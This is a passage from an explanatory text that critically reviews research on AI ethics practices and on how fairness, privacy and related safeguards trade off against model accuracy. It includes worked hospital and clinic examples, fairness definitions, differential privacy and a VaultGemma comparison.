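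McNamara and colleagues suggest that infamous cases may influence developers more than codes do, and a story can make the consequences of a decision more vivid than a clause about avoiding harm. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on the code, because nobody assigned the news story at random. Students who follow the news may already care more about such matters, or may have recognised the dilemma and known which answer would look bad. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write the software, but only one mentioned the scandal, so the same comparison is impossible for them.

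A direct test would cost little. Researchers could give half of a new group of developers a one-page account of the scandal and the other half an equally long account of a technical failure that raised no ethical issues, then present both halves with dilemmas that don't involve cars. If the first half made better choices, the students' result would look more like a real effect. The researchers would still have to retest the developers some months later, because people may forget a story as quickly as a code of ethics.

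### A method that students had to use

An ethics tool may have more influence when people work with it for weeks. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) studied RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through a moral problem and recording the decision. The method supplies no values, so users apply the moral views they already hold.

Five teams of four or five students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland used the RESOLVEDD method during a ten-week course. Each team designed a futuristic product and built a prototype. The teachers required the teams to use the method, gave two lectures on it and met the teams regularly to answer questions. After the course, Vakkuri and Kemell interviewed each team as a group and looked for themes in the transcripts.

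The students disliked the method. One team called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something, and another complained that it gave no answers. None of the teams considered ethics crucial to their success or wanted to keep using the method. The researchers still concluded that it had done some good. Each team had produced a record of its decisions and the reasons for them, and students had discussed how people might misuse their products. One team decided to register its vehicle to the owner's biometric data so that nobody else could use it. The method did not help the teams decide who would be accountable if a product hurt someone.

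Vakkuri and Kemell write that the mere presence of an ethical tool leads developers to take more responsibility, even when they are required to use it. Their study can't establish that, because every team used the tool. The students had also attended lectures on ethics and knew they would have to present their ethical reasoning at the end, and either could have started the same discussions without the tool. Vakkuri and Kemell leave open whether another method would have worked as well.

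The interviews suggest that the method was not what helped. One team got much more out of ordinary conversation about ethical issues, and afterwards had to pick an angle that would fit the nine steps. If a team chooses a design first and fills in the reasons later, the record of decisions is less valuable than it looks, because it shows how the team defends the design, which may differ from how the team arrived at it. An auditor might likewise read in the hospital's paperwork that the developers considered three definitions of fairness, when they had chosen one and only looked up the other two at the end.

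The researchers also conclude that commitment disappears once the outside pressure ends. The students' lack of enthusiasm makes this likely, but nobody checked what they did in their next project. Some may have dropped the nine steps but kept the more valuable habit of asking who could misuse a product.

A better study could use 20 teams instead of five. Teachers could randomly assign ten to use RESOLVEDD and ask the others to spend the same amount of time on an unstructured discussion of ethics. Assessors who did not know which teams had used the method could then count the serious risks each design addressed. If both groups did equally well, teachers could replace the nine-step method with the discussion.

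### What product managers report

Unlike students, product managers often have a boss who wants to launch soon. They decide what a product should do and coordinate the engineers and designers who build it. Earlier research often portrayed them as gatekeepers who can let ethical concerns through or block them. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, about half of them American. All of them used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

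The managers thought they had less power than other people attribute to them. They saw their role as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. Many were unsure what responsible AI required, or felt that responsibility was so widely shared that nobody in particular had it. They could do some things without support from above, such as reviewing their own work or setting rules for private data, but needed the organisation's backing for others, such as commissioning an audit or delaying a launch. At the hospital, a product manager could ask the developers to compare miss rates between patient groups this week, but might need the director's agreement to postpone the model for three months to collect more data.

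The survey results are more encouraging about principles than those of the experiment with the ACM code. Smith and colleagues report that leadership commitment and organisational principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. The two results are compatible, because a written principle may have little influence on its own but much more when a manager knows that the leadership will back anyone who acts on it.

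The figure of 14 is probably a ratio of odds, because Smith and colleagues used logistic regression, which normally gives its results in that form. People often misread such ratios as ratios of probabilities. If 20% of managers without committed leaders carry out some practice, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 14 gives 14 to 4, or 78%, which is still a huge difference but only about four times 20%. The words "up to" also mean that 14 is the largest of several estimates. In a survey of 303 people, the largest estimate is likely to be too high, because chance helped to make it the largest.

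The survey also does not show that the leaders caused the practices. Organisations with committed leaders may also have more money or stricter regulators. Managers who care about ethics may look for such employers, and may notice statements about ethics that their colleagues ignore. Each respondent described the leadership and the practices, so someone fond of the company could rate both too generously. The researchers registered the survey publicly in advance, but that does not rule out any of these explanations.

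It is also unclear how much of this concerns AI products. Managers could qualify for the study by using a chatbot for everyday work, so some of the results may reflect rules against pasting customers' data into a chatbot rather than fixes to biased models. A large company could test the idea more directly by picking half of its product teams at random and assigning each a senior executive with the authority to delay a launch. It could then count how many faults every team, with or without an executive, fixes before release.

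### Ethics teams under competitive pressure

Leaders' commitment may weaken when a competitor is about to release a better product. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through company documents, public statements and reports of disputes, including the departure of AI ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI. He uses the term "ethics suppression" for when a company keeps its ethics reviewers but their advice has little effect on decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its reputation.

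Frimpong found four recurring problems: reviewers lost authority, they had fewer ways to take concerns to senior managers, urgent launches left little time for review, and responsibility was scattered across departments. He concludes that stronger competition can weaken ethical oversight even in companies with well-established procedures.

The conclusion is plausible, but the study has no suitable comparison. Frimpong chose four companies that all claim to develop AI responsibly and all face intense competition. To attribute the problems to competition, he would also need to study companies under less pressure, or the same companies in years when competition was weaker. A hospital or government agency with no competitors might spread responsibility across just as many departments. Public records also overrepresent conflict, because a researcher who resigns in protest is more likely to make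 the news than one who quietly persuades a company to fix a model.

Frimpong had also described most of these problems in a theoretical model before presenting the cases. This is normal in a case study, but it makes supporting examples easier to find than counterexamples. He acknowledges that some organisations may keep strong ethical oversight under pressure. Finding one and studying what it does differently would be at least as useful as another example of failure.

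Company records could provide a real test of whether competition suppresses an ethics team's influence. Suppose the team objects to 20 planned releases in a year, and the company changes or delays 12 of them. The next year a rival begins releasing models twice as fast, the team objects to another 20, and the company changes or delays only 4. This would be good evidence of suppression if the objections were equally serious in both years. Outsiders can't see these records, so a company would have to publish them or a regulator would have to demand them.

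### Paperwork and safety outcomes

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) seems to answer the question about harm directly. It reviews 130 studies and reports a "near-zero correlation" between objective safety outcomes and the paperwork produced under frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's. If that result were established, an organisation would have good reason to doubt that completing the paperwork makes its AI safer.

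But the three researchers don't appear to have calculated a correlation. They would have needed a set of organisations, a score for each one's paperwork and a count of each one's safety failures. The review gives no coefficient, no number of organisations and no method for combining the studies. Elsewhere it makes a more modest claim, which the other reviews support, that the paperwork is "unlinked" to measurable reductions in harm. Researchers have rarely studied whether the paperwork affects what happens to users, which is different from studying it and finding no connection.

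Amin and colleagues describe all 130 studies as empirical, but their criteria allow designs for new frameworks and analyses of legal doctrine, which need not include data on outcomes. They write that their searches returned 4,286 records, but the counts in their table of results by database add up to 589. They also say in one place that they excluded 388 reports because of subject and type of publication, and in another that they excluded them because of quality.

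Amin and colleagues also overstate the evidence against codes of ethics when they cite a study by Amoozegar and colleagues. That study found that codes had no significant direct influence on decisions and worked entirely through people's intentions. Amin and colleagues take this to mean that codes fail unless something enforces them. But codes that change intentions can still affect decisions, just as a campaign that works only by making drivers intend to wear seat belts can still save lives.

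Even a properly calculated correlation could mislead. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, half have low-risk AI systems and half have high-risk ones, and thorough paperwork halves the number of incidents.

| | Without thorough paperwork | With thorough paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk companies | 40 companies, 4 incidents each | 10 companies, 2 incidents each |
| High-risk companies | 10 companies, 12 incidents each | 40 companies, 6 incidents each |
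| Average for all companies | 5.6 incidents | 5.2 incidents |

The averages in the bottom row are almost equal because companies with dangerous systems do most of the paperwork. Someone who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that the paperwork was nearly useless. Paperwork can also look more effective than it is if careful companies write more documents and would have had fewer incidents anyway.

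To avoid both mistakes, Amin and colleagues call for field studies that match AI systems under strict release checks with similar systems under ordinary monitoring and record incidents and harm to users in each group. They also propose a new framework with automatic checks that block unsafe releases. This framework would need the same kind of study before anyone could say that it prevents harm.

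## When a safeguard costs performance and when it only seems to

At the hospital, accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.55% when the developers lowered the threshold for group B, so equalizing miss rates appears to have reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. That figure could be misleading. The developers may have overlooked a way to close the gap with less loss of accuracy, the difference may be due to chance, or the records they used to calculate accuracy may be wrong.

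### The Pareto frontier

Suppose the hospital has three versions of its model.

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in miss rates | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.35% | 15 points | Yes |
| Lower threshold for group B | 93.55% | 0 points | Yes |
| Retrained with a penalty for unfairness | 93.00% | 4 points | No |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both qualities and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no other option dominates. The retrained version is off the frontier because the lower threshold gives higher accuracy and a smaller gap. A manager who compared the retrained version only with the original would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 1.35 points, when the hospital can close the gap completely and lower accuracy by only 0.8.

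A trade-off is real only between options on the frontier, and the frontier can move. If the developers collect more records from group B and train a version with 94.6% accuracy and a gap of 3 points, the new version beats the original on both measures, so the original is no longer on the frontier. Closing the remaining 3-point gap may still reduce accuracy.

This frontier covers only the models one team built. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) worked out the frontier over every possible decision rule, given what is known about each person. They considered yes-or-no decisions and fairness scores that compare the average effect on each group. The best achievable combinations of fairness and performance depend on the population, the fairness score and how much each kind of error matters, but not on whether developers adjust the data, the training or the finished model.

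They also proved that every rule on this frontier applies a threshold to each person's probability of having the outcome, with a separate threshold for each group if necessary. The simplest case shows why. If the hospital flags someone in group B with a 10% chance of disease and passes over someone in the same group with a 30% chance, swapping the two would find more disease on average without changing the number of people flagged in group B.

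When a fairness score counts how much a decision helps or hurts someone, the best rule can be to select people below a threshold instead of above it. A lender might then have to prefer applicants who are less likely to repay, which few people would call fair to those in the same group who are more likely to repay. Being on the frontier therefore shows only that a rule can't improve on fairness or performance without losing some of the other, and choosing between the rules on it is a separate decision.

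### Demographic parity and equalised odds

What fairness costs depends heavily on which definition the hospital adopts. Let Y be 1 for a person who has the disease and 0 for one who doesn't, let Ŷ be 1 if the model flags that person, and let A be the person's group. *Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The *parity gap* is the difference between the two sides. *Equalised odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares only people whose true condition is the same:

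P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this means that ill people in both groups have the same chance of being found. The hospital requires only this condition, which is known as *equal opportunity*. With y = 0, it means that healthy people in both groups have the same chance of a false alarm. The hospital gave up this second condition when it lowered the threshold for group B.

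Suppose a clinic has 1,000 city patients and 1,000 rural patients, and half of the city patients and 20% of the rural patients have a disease. A perfectly accurate model flags exactly the 500 city patients and 200 rural patients who are ill, so it has a parity gap of 30 percentage points.

If the clinic flags the same share of each group, say 35%, it must miss 150 ill city patients and flag 150 healthy rural ones. Those 300 errors among 2,000 people lower accuracy to 85%. Changing the rate doesn't reduce the errors. At 50% the clinic finds everyone who is ill but wrongly flags 300 healthy rural patients, and at 20% it misses 300 ill city patients.

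Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no method can escape this. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates:

error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ |true rate in group a − true rate in group b|

If 20% of a group is ill and the clinic flags 35% of it, at least 15% of the group are false alarms. Here the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so the average error rate is at least 15% if the groups are the same size.

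The overall loss of accuracy can look much smaller when the groups differ in size. If the clinic had 1,800 city patients and 200 rural ones, it could flag half of each group and make only 60 errors, an accuracy of 97%. But all 60 errors would be false alarms for rural patients, 30% of whom would get one.

Equalised odds does not reduce accuracy in this example, because the perfect model already satisfies it. The model finds every ill person and raises no false alarms in either group. Anyone who says that fairness lowers this clinic's accuracy by 15 points is referring to demographic parity.

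Real models make mistakes, and when they do, equalised odds can reduce accuracy too. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the loss of accuracy under equal opportunity to measurements that separate ill from healthy people less well in one group. Suppose half of each group is ill and the clinic relies on a blood test. Healthy people average 1 on the test. Ill people average 4 in the city but only 3 in the countryside, perhaps because the samples spend longer in transit. Results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

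The most accurate threshold is halfway between the two averages, which misses 6.7% of ill people in the city and 15.9% in the countryside. To bring the rural miss rate down to 6.7%, the clinic has to lower the rural threshold from 2 to 1.5. False alarms there rise from 15.9% to 30.9%, and accuracy for rural patients falls from 84.1% to 81.2%. The clinic can't avoid this loss of accuracy if it has only this test, but it could if a second test made it possible to separate ill from healthy patients as well in the countryside as in the city. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition for when collecting extra information helps in this way.

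Imposing several definitions of fairness together makes a loss of performance harder to avoid. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports tests with four fairness constraints at once, on American census data and on COMPAS, the program discussed earlier that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Even an idealised "oracle" method lost accuracy, so the loss probably didn't come from poor engineering.

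### When the records are wrong

The example so far assumes that the clinic knows who is ill. Suppose instead that half of the rural patients are ill as well, but 300 of those who are ill have never been diagnosed because they rarely see a doctor. The records still show 500 cases in the city and 200 in the countryside.

| Whom the clinic flags | Accuracy if the records are right | Accuracy if 300 rural cases are missing |
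|---|---|---|
| The 500 city and 200 rural patients with a recorded diagnosis | 100% | 85% |
| 500 patients in each group | 85% | Up to 100% |

A developer who checks both models against the records will find that the one with equal selection scores 15 points lower, whether or not the records are complete. If the records are missing 300 cases, that loss isn't real, and the model that looked perfect misses 300 ill people.

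Equal selection doesn't automatically raise accuracy. The clinic must flag 300 more rural patients. If it picks them at random from the 800 without a diagnosis, only about 112 will be ill, and accuracy against the truth will fall to 81%. Accuracy will exceed the original 85% only if more than half of the 300 are ill. That is likely if ill patients without a diagnosis have the same symptoms as those with one, because the model can then rank them highly.

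Equalised odds does not reveal the problem, for the same reason that undiagnosed patients in group B could hide the hospital's gap in miss rates. The first model passes when checked against the records, but it actually finds all the ill people in the city and only 40% of those in the countryside. The 30-point parity gap is visible, but it would be just as large if rural patients really were healthier. The clinic can check whether the records are missing cases by scanning 40 rural patients, picked at random from the 800 without a diagnosis. About 15 of the 40 will turn out to be ill if 300 cases are missing, and none will if the records are right.

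Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), studied this problem in simulations, where they knew the true answers. In one set of experiments, they treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS data as true, corrupted some of them to the disadvantage of one group, and trained models on the corrupted labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

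To get this result, Wick and colleagues first selected data in which both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. In the unaltered data the rates differed, and enforcing fairness at first reduced accuracy, even when measured against the original labels. It improved accuracy only after they had corrupted enough of those labels. They tell readers to reject their conclusions where the assumption of equal true rates doesn't hold. The simulations therefore show that biased labels can create the appearance of a trade-off, but not how often this happens in practice.

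Wick and colleagues also tested *selection bias*, where the training sample contains too few positive cases from one group. Two standard fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which the researchers had designed to use extra unlabelled data, did not. One of the two that failed was reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. *How to be fair?* (2024) finds that reweighting deals with selection bias but not with biased labels. The two results are compatible because Wick and colleagues' data had both problems.

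Dutta and colleagues prove that whenever a fair model looks less accurate than it could be on the available data, there exist "ideal" data on which the same model is both fair and as accurate as possible. They conclude that developers should judge accuracy against ideal data, but they prove only that such data are mathematically possible. The clinic can always imagine a rural population for which equal selection would be right, but it still has to find out whether its own patients match that population.

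Evidence from real people is scarce because it requires a record of both the biased answers and the true ones. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one such dataset, which contains human predictions of how 856 school pupils would do, along with the pupils' actual results. The researchers trained models on the human predictions and applied fairness methods of varying strength. As fairness rose, accuracy fell when measured against the human predictions but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best apparent trade-offs did worse on the actual results.

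This is better evidence than a simulation, although 856 pupils is a small sample and the labels are unusual. They are people's guesses about who will fall ill, whereas most hospitals train models on diagnoses.

For COMPAS, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that society doesn't sacrifice accuracy for fairness, because the data are an imprecise guide to what courts want to know. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, so a tool can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime. But it is hard to establish that this has happened, because doing so requires an estimate of how many crimes in each group lead to no arrest, which arrest records can't provide.

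### Costs that a better method avoids

Sometimes the records are good but the developers have picked a poor method. Defrance and colleagues also compared ten fairness methods on American census data, which they consider free of label bias. In one task, a model without any safeguard was 78.8% accurate. They then limited how far any group's selection rate could differ from the overall rate, checking attributes such as sex, age and race one at a time. Only two methods met a limit of 10%. One was 77.5% accurate and the other 49.6%, about the same as random guessing.

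A developer who had tried only the worse method would have concluded that fairness lowers performance by 29 points. The better method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, lowers it by 1.3 points. Someone may find a method that lowers it even less, so 1.3 points is an upper limit on the loss that fairness requires, but that loss is probably not zero.

The model used for comparison matters as well. If developers tune a new fairness method carefully and compare it with a carelessly trained ordinary model, the method will seem to improve fairness without reducing performance. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares a range of bias-reduction methods with properly tuned ordinary models on seven image datasets, two of which concern skin cancer. It counts a method as achieving fairness without harm only if no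 group ends up with worse predictions than before.

Many of the specialised methods didn't reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. *Data augmentation*, in which developers add altered copies of the training images (rotated or recoloured, for example), often improved both fairness and accuracy. This suggests that many ordinary models fall well short of the best achievable trade-off between the two, and that a team should try better training before it accepts a loss in performance.

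Some comparisons use a very weak baseline. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) covers ten decision tasks and six models, and compares methods with Fairea, a standard trade-off baseline. Fairea represents the result of making a model fairer by changing its decisions at random. This is a sensible minimum because it requires no skill, yet the paper reports that its best method beat it in only 79.9% of cases.

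The opposite mistake is to blame fairness for a loss that something else caused. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a popular tool that adjusts a finished model's thresholds to data from areas such as criminal justice, lending and health. On data about which law graduates pass the bar exam, the tool cut the parity gap by 96% to 97% for three kinds of model. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points for one, 14.8 for another and only 1.0 for the third.

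Those large costs may not come from the fairness constraint alone, because the tool changed two things at once. Besides equalising selection rates, it chose thresholds to maximise *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model classifies correctly. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, this can lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint. At the hospital, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so tuning for balanced accuracy means accepting many more false alarms. Narla acknowledges the problem. Separating the two effects would also require tuning a model for balanced accuracy without the fairness constraint.

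In Narla's loan data, one model predicted default almost 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest before the adjustment. Afterwards the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income group would default, compared with under 4% overall before and an actual rate of 20%. A lender using the adjusted model would turn away far more poor applicants than before, even though someone who saw only the ratio would consider the adjustment a success.

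### Small costs in public programmes

The best evidence that fairness can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy comes from programmes that help a limited number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four cases in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They built three of the models with government agencies and the fourth on public data.

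| Programme | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of going back to jail | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out | Pupils of normal age and pupils old for their year |
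| School crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 requests likely to go unfunded | Poorer schools and others |

The researchers measured performance by *precision*, the share of selected cases that really had the problem. For fairness, they compared *recall*, the share of cases with the problem that the programme reached. Without adjustment, recall was at least 50% higher for one group than for the other, and in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%. They then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the thresholds on past data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to.

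The disparities shrank greatly, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes. Precision probably changed so little because adjusting the thresholds affects only people near the cut-off, whose risks are similar. Suppose the Kansas programme replaces 50 of its 500 people. If those who lose their places have a 40% chance of returning to jail and those who gain them have a 36% chance, the programme can expect to reach two fewer people who need it, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points.

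This doesn't contradict Zhao and Gordon's theorem, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall, not selection rates. If the Kansas programme had to select equal shares of groups with very different needs, it could lose a lot more. A loss of one point can also matter, since among 10,000 pupils it means that 100 who were going to drop out get no help. But the study refutes the idea that greater fairness always noticeably reduces performance.

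Other recent results also show small losses. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports a method that brings the fairness gap close to zero while losing about 1% accuracy compared with the best alternatives. It is important to know whether a test could have detected losses this small.

### A drop from 88% to 86%

In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system that trains models, checks them for fairness and blocks the release of any that fail. It is a rare attempt to turn ethical principles into a working control. Their main test used heart disease records from Cleveland. The ordinary model was 88% accurate and had a parity gap of 0.31 between men and women. Reweighting reduced the gap to 0.04 and accuracy to 86%. They report that the fall in accuracy was not statistically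 significant (p = 0.12) and conclude that fairness improved without a consequential loss.

The Cleveland dataset has 303 patients, and the researchers set aside 20% of them, about 61 people, for the final test. Each patient in the test accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so the fall from 88% to 86% amounts to roughly one patient.

If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 61, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 10. The result is therefore compatible with no loss of accuracy or with a loss that no hospital would accept.

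The researchers also don't name the test that gave their p-value of 0.12. A standard comparison of 88% and 86% with 61 patients each gives p = 0.74. They may have repeated the training many times and compared the runs, but this shows only how much the result depends on chance in the training procedure and doesn't increase the number of patients.

The formula used earlier for the health ministry's trial gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size:

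n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.87 × 0.13) + 0.84 × √(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.86 × 0.14))² / (0.88 − 0.86)² ≈ 4,400

That is 4,400 patients for each model, if each is tested on different people. Testing both models on the same people takes far fewer, because the models make the same prediction for most patients and only the differing predictions affect the comparison. If only the ordinary model is right for 4% of patients and only the reweighted model is right for 2%, the study needs about 1,200 patients in total, which is still about 20 times as many as the Cleveland test had.

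A team that wants to show that a safeguard doesn't reduce performance too much should decide before the study how large a loss it would accept, say two points. It can then claim success only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that limit. Small studies have wide confidence intervals, so they make this standard harder to meet, even though they make it easier to report "no significant loss."

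Chance can also distort the fairness figures. In Narla's COMPAS test data, which included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, one model had an equalised odds gap of 1.0, the largest possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to about 0.3.

Another problem with the Cleveland figures is that Hossain and colleagues report running their first fairness audit before training any model, when there were no predictions to audit. The audit gave a parity gap of 0.312 and an equalised odds gap of exactly zero. If the recorded diagnoses are used as predictions, the equalised odds gap is always zero and the parity gap is the difference in recorded disease rates between men and women. The 0.312 therefore seems to reflect a difference between the patients, not the behaviour of the model.

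If so, the later figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose 55% of the men and 24% of the women have a diagnosis, and a model correctly classifies 86% of ill people and 86% of healthy people of each sex. It will flag 54% of the men and 31% of the women, a parity gap of about 0.22. Letting the model's error rates differ between the sexes by the reported equalised odds gap of 0.03 could lower the parity gap to about 0.19, but not to 0.04. Perhaps the researchers calculated some of the figures on different data.

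They offer a second argument that the safeguard did no harm, based on a larger set of 70,000 records. It uses *net benefit*, a score that adds credit for each ill person a model finds and subtracts a smaller amount for each false alarm. At the risk threshold they highlight, the ordinary and adjusted models both score 0.412. But treating every patient without a model scores 0.411. A useless model could therefore score almost as high, so the tie is weak evidence about whether the safeguard hurt performance.

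The system's control also seems to have let through a model it should have blocked. Its rule blocks any model with a parity gap above 0.05. According to the abstract, the gap in production stayed within that limit, but the results section gives a production gap of 0.07 and describes it as compliant.

Even a much larger test on the same kind of records would not answer the clinic's question. The reweighting makes men and women appear equally likely to be ill in the training data. If doctors had overlooked heart disease in many of the women, this could help the model find it. If the women did have less heart disease, it would make the model more likely to classify healthy women as ill or miss ill men. Someone would have to examine women whose records show no disease to find out which is true.

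## What privacy, robustness and explanation cost, alone and together

Besides fairness, the hospital promised to protect patients' privacy and explain the model's decisions. It may also want a model that still works if someone tampers with a scan. Safeguards for privacy, explanation and robustness can lower accuracy, and one safeguard can undo part of another.

### How differential privacy works

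Deleting names from the records does not fully protect patients, because a trained model can reveal information about people in its training data. In a *membership inference attack*, someone who already has a person's data queries the model to find out whether that person was in the training set. If every patient in the training set attended a cancer clinic, a successful attack reveals that this person did too. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the model protects privacy, since a better attacker might succeed.

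*Differential privacy* limits what any attack can achieve. Suppose the hospital trains its model once with a certain patient's record and once without it. Training includes random noise, so each run could produce many different models. For any set S of possible models, the definition requires:

P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ

The same must hold with "with" and "without" swapped. ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. If both were zero, no single record could affect the model, so it couldn't learn anything from the data.

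A value of ε is easier to judge by what an attacker could learn. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a patient is in the training data. The table shows the most certain the attacker could become, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

Real attackers usually do much worse than this. But at an ε of 8 or more, the guarantee itself promises very little.

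The standard training method is DP-SGD, which Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, sets out in formulas. In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of patients and calculates a *gradient* for each one, which is the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that patient. It then moves the model a small step along the average gradient. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

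1. It *clips* each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C, so that no patient can have more than a fixed influence.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
3. It divides the result by the batch size, moves the model, and counts the step against the privacy budget.

Developers who want more training steps must therefore add more noise or accept a larger ε.

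To see why small groups suffer most, suppose a batch has 95 patients from group A, whom the model already handles well, and 5 from group B, whom it often gets wrong. Each patient's gradient has length 1 in group A and length 10 in group B, and gradients within a group point the same way. Without clipping, group B contributes 50 out of 145, about a third. Clipping with C set to 1 shortens group B's gradients to length 1, so the group contributes only 5 out of 100. If the noise typically has size 5, it is as large as group B's whole contribution but only about a twentieth of group A's.

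Cresswell names this uneven clipping, not the noise, as the main reason DP-SGD widens accuracy gaps between groups. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. Setting C to 10 avoids all clipping but also increases the noise tenfold, to 50, which again matches group B's contribution.

More data reduces the relative effect of the noise. If the hospital had 100 times as many patients and used batches 100 times as large, group B would contribute 500 after clipping, and the noise would still be 5. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that privacy noise affects fairness less with more data or a larger ε, but that the effect remains in small or unbalanced datasets.

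### Language models that learn privately

Google had plenty of data when it built VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy throughout. Each training step averaged gradients from about 518,000 passages of text, and ε was 2.

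That guarantee covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not a person. It also treats each copy of a document separately, and some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, so the effective ε for a short document with seven copies could be as high as 14.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, another Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. Neither comparison model was trained with differential privacy.

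| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA, on social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| ARC-Easy, on school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, on choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, on general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe and different data. In return, VaultGemma did not seem to memorise its training text. The researchers gave it the beginnings of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, while every other Gemma model sometimes did.

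The largest loss in the table is in general knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied this loss by having models write encyclopedia articles and checking each claim against Wikipedia. On 231 science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. An ordinary model twice VaultGemma's size, trained on the same data, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although all the Wikipedia articles were newer than its training data.

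Differential privacy makes such a loss likely, because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a personal secret. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models tend to state something false rather than omit the fact. Such an error would be dangerous in a summary of a patient's treatment.

They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data, over 15 passes. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at an ε of 13 or below the model learned none of them. These thresholds come from a small dataset and do not carry over to VaultGemma. At an ε of 2, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims on AI topics were still correct, compared with 27.7% of GPT-2's, though most of the topics were too recent for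 GPT-2 to know.

Common tests can miss this kind of damage. Many researchers judge private models by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, privately trained models often had better perplexity than ordinary ones while getting fewer facts right. This weakens a favourable result in *LLM-CEG* (2026), where private models had a perplexity of about 120 and the ordinary model about 180. *LLM-CEG* attributes the difference to the ordinary model overfitting to its clinical training text. Stopping its training earlier might have removed the difference. The test also used 50 sentences with no clinical content, so it couldn't show whether the private models had learned any medicine.

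### Robustness and explanation

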